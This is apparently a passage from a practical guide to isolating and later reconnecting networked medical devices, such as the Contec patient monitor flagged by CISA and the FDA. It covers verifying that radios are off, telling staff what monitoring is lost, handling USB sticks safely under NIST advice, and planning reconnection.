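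Affected devices can be hard to find. CISA warned that resellers put their own labels on the Contec monitor. One version is labeled the Epsimed MN-120, so a hospital that searched its records only for "Contec" would have missed that version.

Checking the settings menu isn't enough to confirm that every radio is off, because a device can re-enable its own connection, as the Contec monitor does. The manufacturer's list of radios and ports is a good place to start, but it may be incomplete. The FDA notes that users can miss a source of risk if a manufacturer doesn't disclose every communication interface. Someone should therefore also monitor the device for signals, for long enough to catch infrequent transmissions. If a device transmits for one minute at a random time each day, a one-hour check has only about a 4% chance of catching it.

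With an implant, the doctor can check in the clinic that the programmer no longer connects from across the room but still connects through the wand. Checking the wand connection is just as important, because an emergency team may need it.

If nobody is responsible for the link, a technician may restore it by mistake. A loose network cable next to an empty socket looks like a fault, and someone who doesn't know why it was unplugged will probably plug it back in. A cover on the socket and a label with a name and phone number would prevent most of these mistakes.

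Users need to know, in practical terms, what the device no longer does. Nurses who watch a central screen need to know that an empty space means a monitor is disconnected, not that the patient is fine. A patient whose bedside monitor has stopped reporting should know that nobody will call about an abnormal rhythm, so that they don't ignore symptoms because they think the clinic is watching. If the device used AI on a server, staff should also know which results will no longer appear and what to do instead. For the Contec monitors, the FDA also told staff to compare the vital signs on the screen with the patient's actual condition, which they can do with or without a network.

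### Carrying files in safely

Someone has to bring updates to a disconnected device, usually on a memory stick. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), a two-page guide from the American standards agency, advises organisations to buy and label their own sticks and distrust all others. Only named people should use them, and only for approved purposes. Staff should scan each stick before and after use, reformat it before moving it to different equipment, and lock or block any ports they don't need.

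The scanning computer should stay outside the isolated network so it can keep receiving updates. If the isolated device is too old to run a scanner, staff should check the USB stick on another machine.

NIST also recommends checking each file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the file, the fingerprint will almost certainly change too. The owner should get the correct fingerprint from the manufacturer by a separate route, because an attacker who can replace the file on a website may also be able to replace the fingerprint next to it. A matching fingerprint shows that the file is the one the manufacturer released, but that file could still be faulty.

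Write protection stops a machine from saving anything to the USB stick, so an infected machine can't pass malicious software through it to the next device on the technician's round. This is valuable in a hospital where one person updates 300 pumps with the same stick. Write protection doesn't protect the machine the stick is plugged into.

NIST advises keeping a log of who used which USB stick, where and when, and setting machines to raise an alert whenever someone inserts one. An alert with no matching log entry means somebody has bypassed the procedure. The explanation is usually innocent but worth finding out the same day.

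### Reconnecting

Disconnecting a device does not repair it. The FDA warned that a Contec monitor, or any network it had been connected to, might already be compromised. So a hospital that unplugged its monitors still had to check the rest of its network.

Before restoring a link, the owner should be able to say what has changed since it was cut, for example that the manufacturer has fixed the weakness or that the threat has passed. The device should then get its missed updates while still disconnected, so that it doesn't go back online with known flaws. If an intruder may have altered the firmware, reloading it from a trusted copy is safer than trying to find every change.

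A device with AI may download a newer model as soon as it connects. By then, staff will have spent months learning the old model's mistakes and may have adjusted the settings to allow for them. They should find out which version the device will download and test it on one unit before connecting the others.

The owner also needs a date for repeating the original comparison, because a temporary cut can last for years if nobody is responsible for ending it, and missed updates make it more harmful over time. Suppose a cut prevents an average of 110 deaths a year but causes 100 through lost monitoring, and each month without updates adds 2 deaths a year to the number it causes. After five months, the cut causes deaths at the same rate as it prevents them, even though the threat has not changed.
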